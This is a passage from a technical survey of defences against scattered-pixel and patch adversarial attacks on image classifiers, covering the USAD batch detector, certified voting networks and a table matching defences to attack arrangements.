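*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, instead of judging each image alone. Its detector uses the features that a classifier computes just before choosing a label. It compares how widely these features are spread in each set and, separately, how they respond when random noise is added to each image. To set the alarm threshold, the detector repeatedly shuffles the images between the two sets and records how large the difference becomes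 by chance.

On CIFAR-10, with batches of 50 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, USAD detected every batch in tests with attacks on 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels, which is 1% to 10% of a 32 × 32 image. So scattered corruption is detectable in practice, but every image in these batches was a successful attack. Zhou and colleagues also tested batches that mixed clean images with attacks that faintly changed every pixel. Detection fell to 90% when 60% of the images were clean and to 35% when 80% were. A single attacked image in a batch of 50 would probably go unnoticed.

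The adaptive test of USAD also used only faint changes to every pixel. USAD still caught 81.8% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of twenty, but an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount might do better or worse. An alarm does not identify the bad image or its corrupted pixels, and a harmless change such as a new camera can also trigger one. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per batch, a million clean images in batches of 50 would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

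Measured robustness to scattered pixels also depends heavily on the attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that networks trained against one scattered-pixel attack correctly classified 75% to 84% of test images under that attack, but only 35% to 61% under a random search.

### Defences that cover both arrangements

In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) certify labels against a small number of changed pixels anywhere in the image, which includes small patches. They divide the pixels among many networks so that no two share a pixel, and let the networks vote. Each changed pixel can then affect only one vote. If "dog" has 40 votes and "cat" has 13, the attacker must switch 14 votes from "dog" to "cat" to put "cat" ahead, so the label is safe against changes to any 13 pixels.

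The median certificate on CIFAR-10 was also 13 pixels, compared with 10 for the best earlier method. That covers a 3 × 3 patch but not a 4 × 4 one. PatchCleanser certifies 89.1% of CIFAR-10 images against patches of about 5 × 5. Giving each network a compact block of pixels would help against patches. If the blocks were 4 × 4, a 5 × 5 patch could touch at most four of them, so a lead of nine votes would protect against any such patch, and also against changes to any four pixels in the image. But a network given only 16 pixels will seldom recognise anything, so leads of that size may be rare.

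The choice of defence therefore depends on which arrangement the defender expects:

| Arrangement | Suitable defence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About ten free pixels | voting networks or randomized ablation | proved |
| One compact patch | masks at every position | proved, up to the assumed size |
| Two patches | combinations of masks | proved, but slow and less accurate |
| Several strong patches | SpaNN for a warning, SuperPure for a label | tests, with limited adaptive attacks |
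| Many faint pieces | SuperPure+ | one test with an unaware attacker |
| Up to a hundred free pixels | USAD | tests on batches made up entirely of attacks |

A defender who wants warnings can combine the methods in the first two rows. The system would use an ordinary network's label and raise a warning if any mask changes that label or if the voting networks disagree with it. A patch of the assumed size could not produce a wrong label without triggering the first kind of warning, and a few free pixels could not do so without triggering the second. These guarantees would hold for every photograph that meets both conditions when clean. The system would also raise a warning for each clean photograph that the voting networks get wrong, which could happen often because they see so little of the picture. Neither guarantee would cover a hundred scattered pixels or a dozen small patches.
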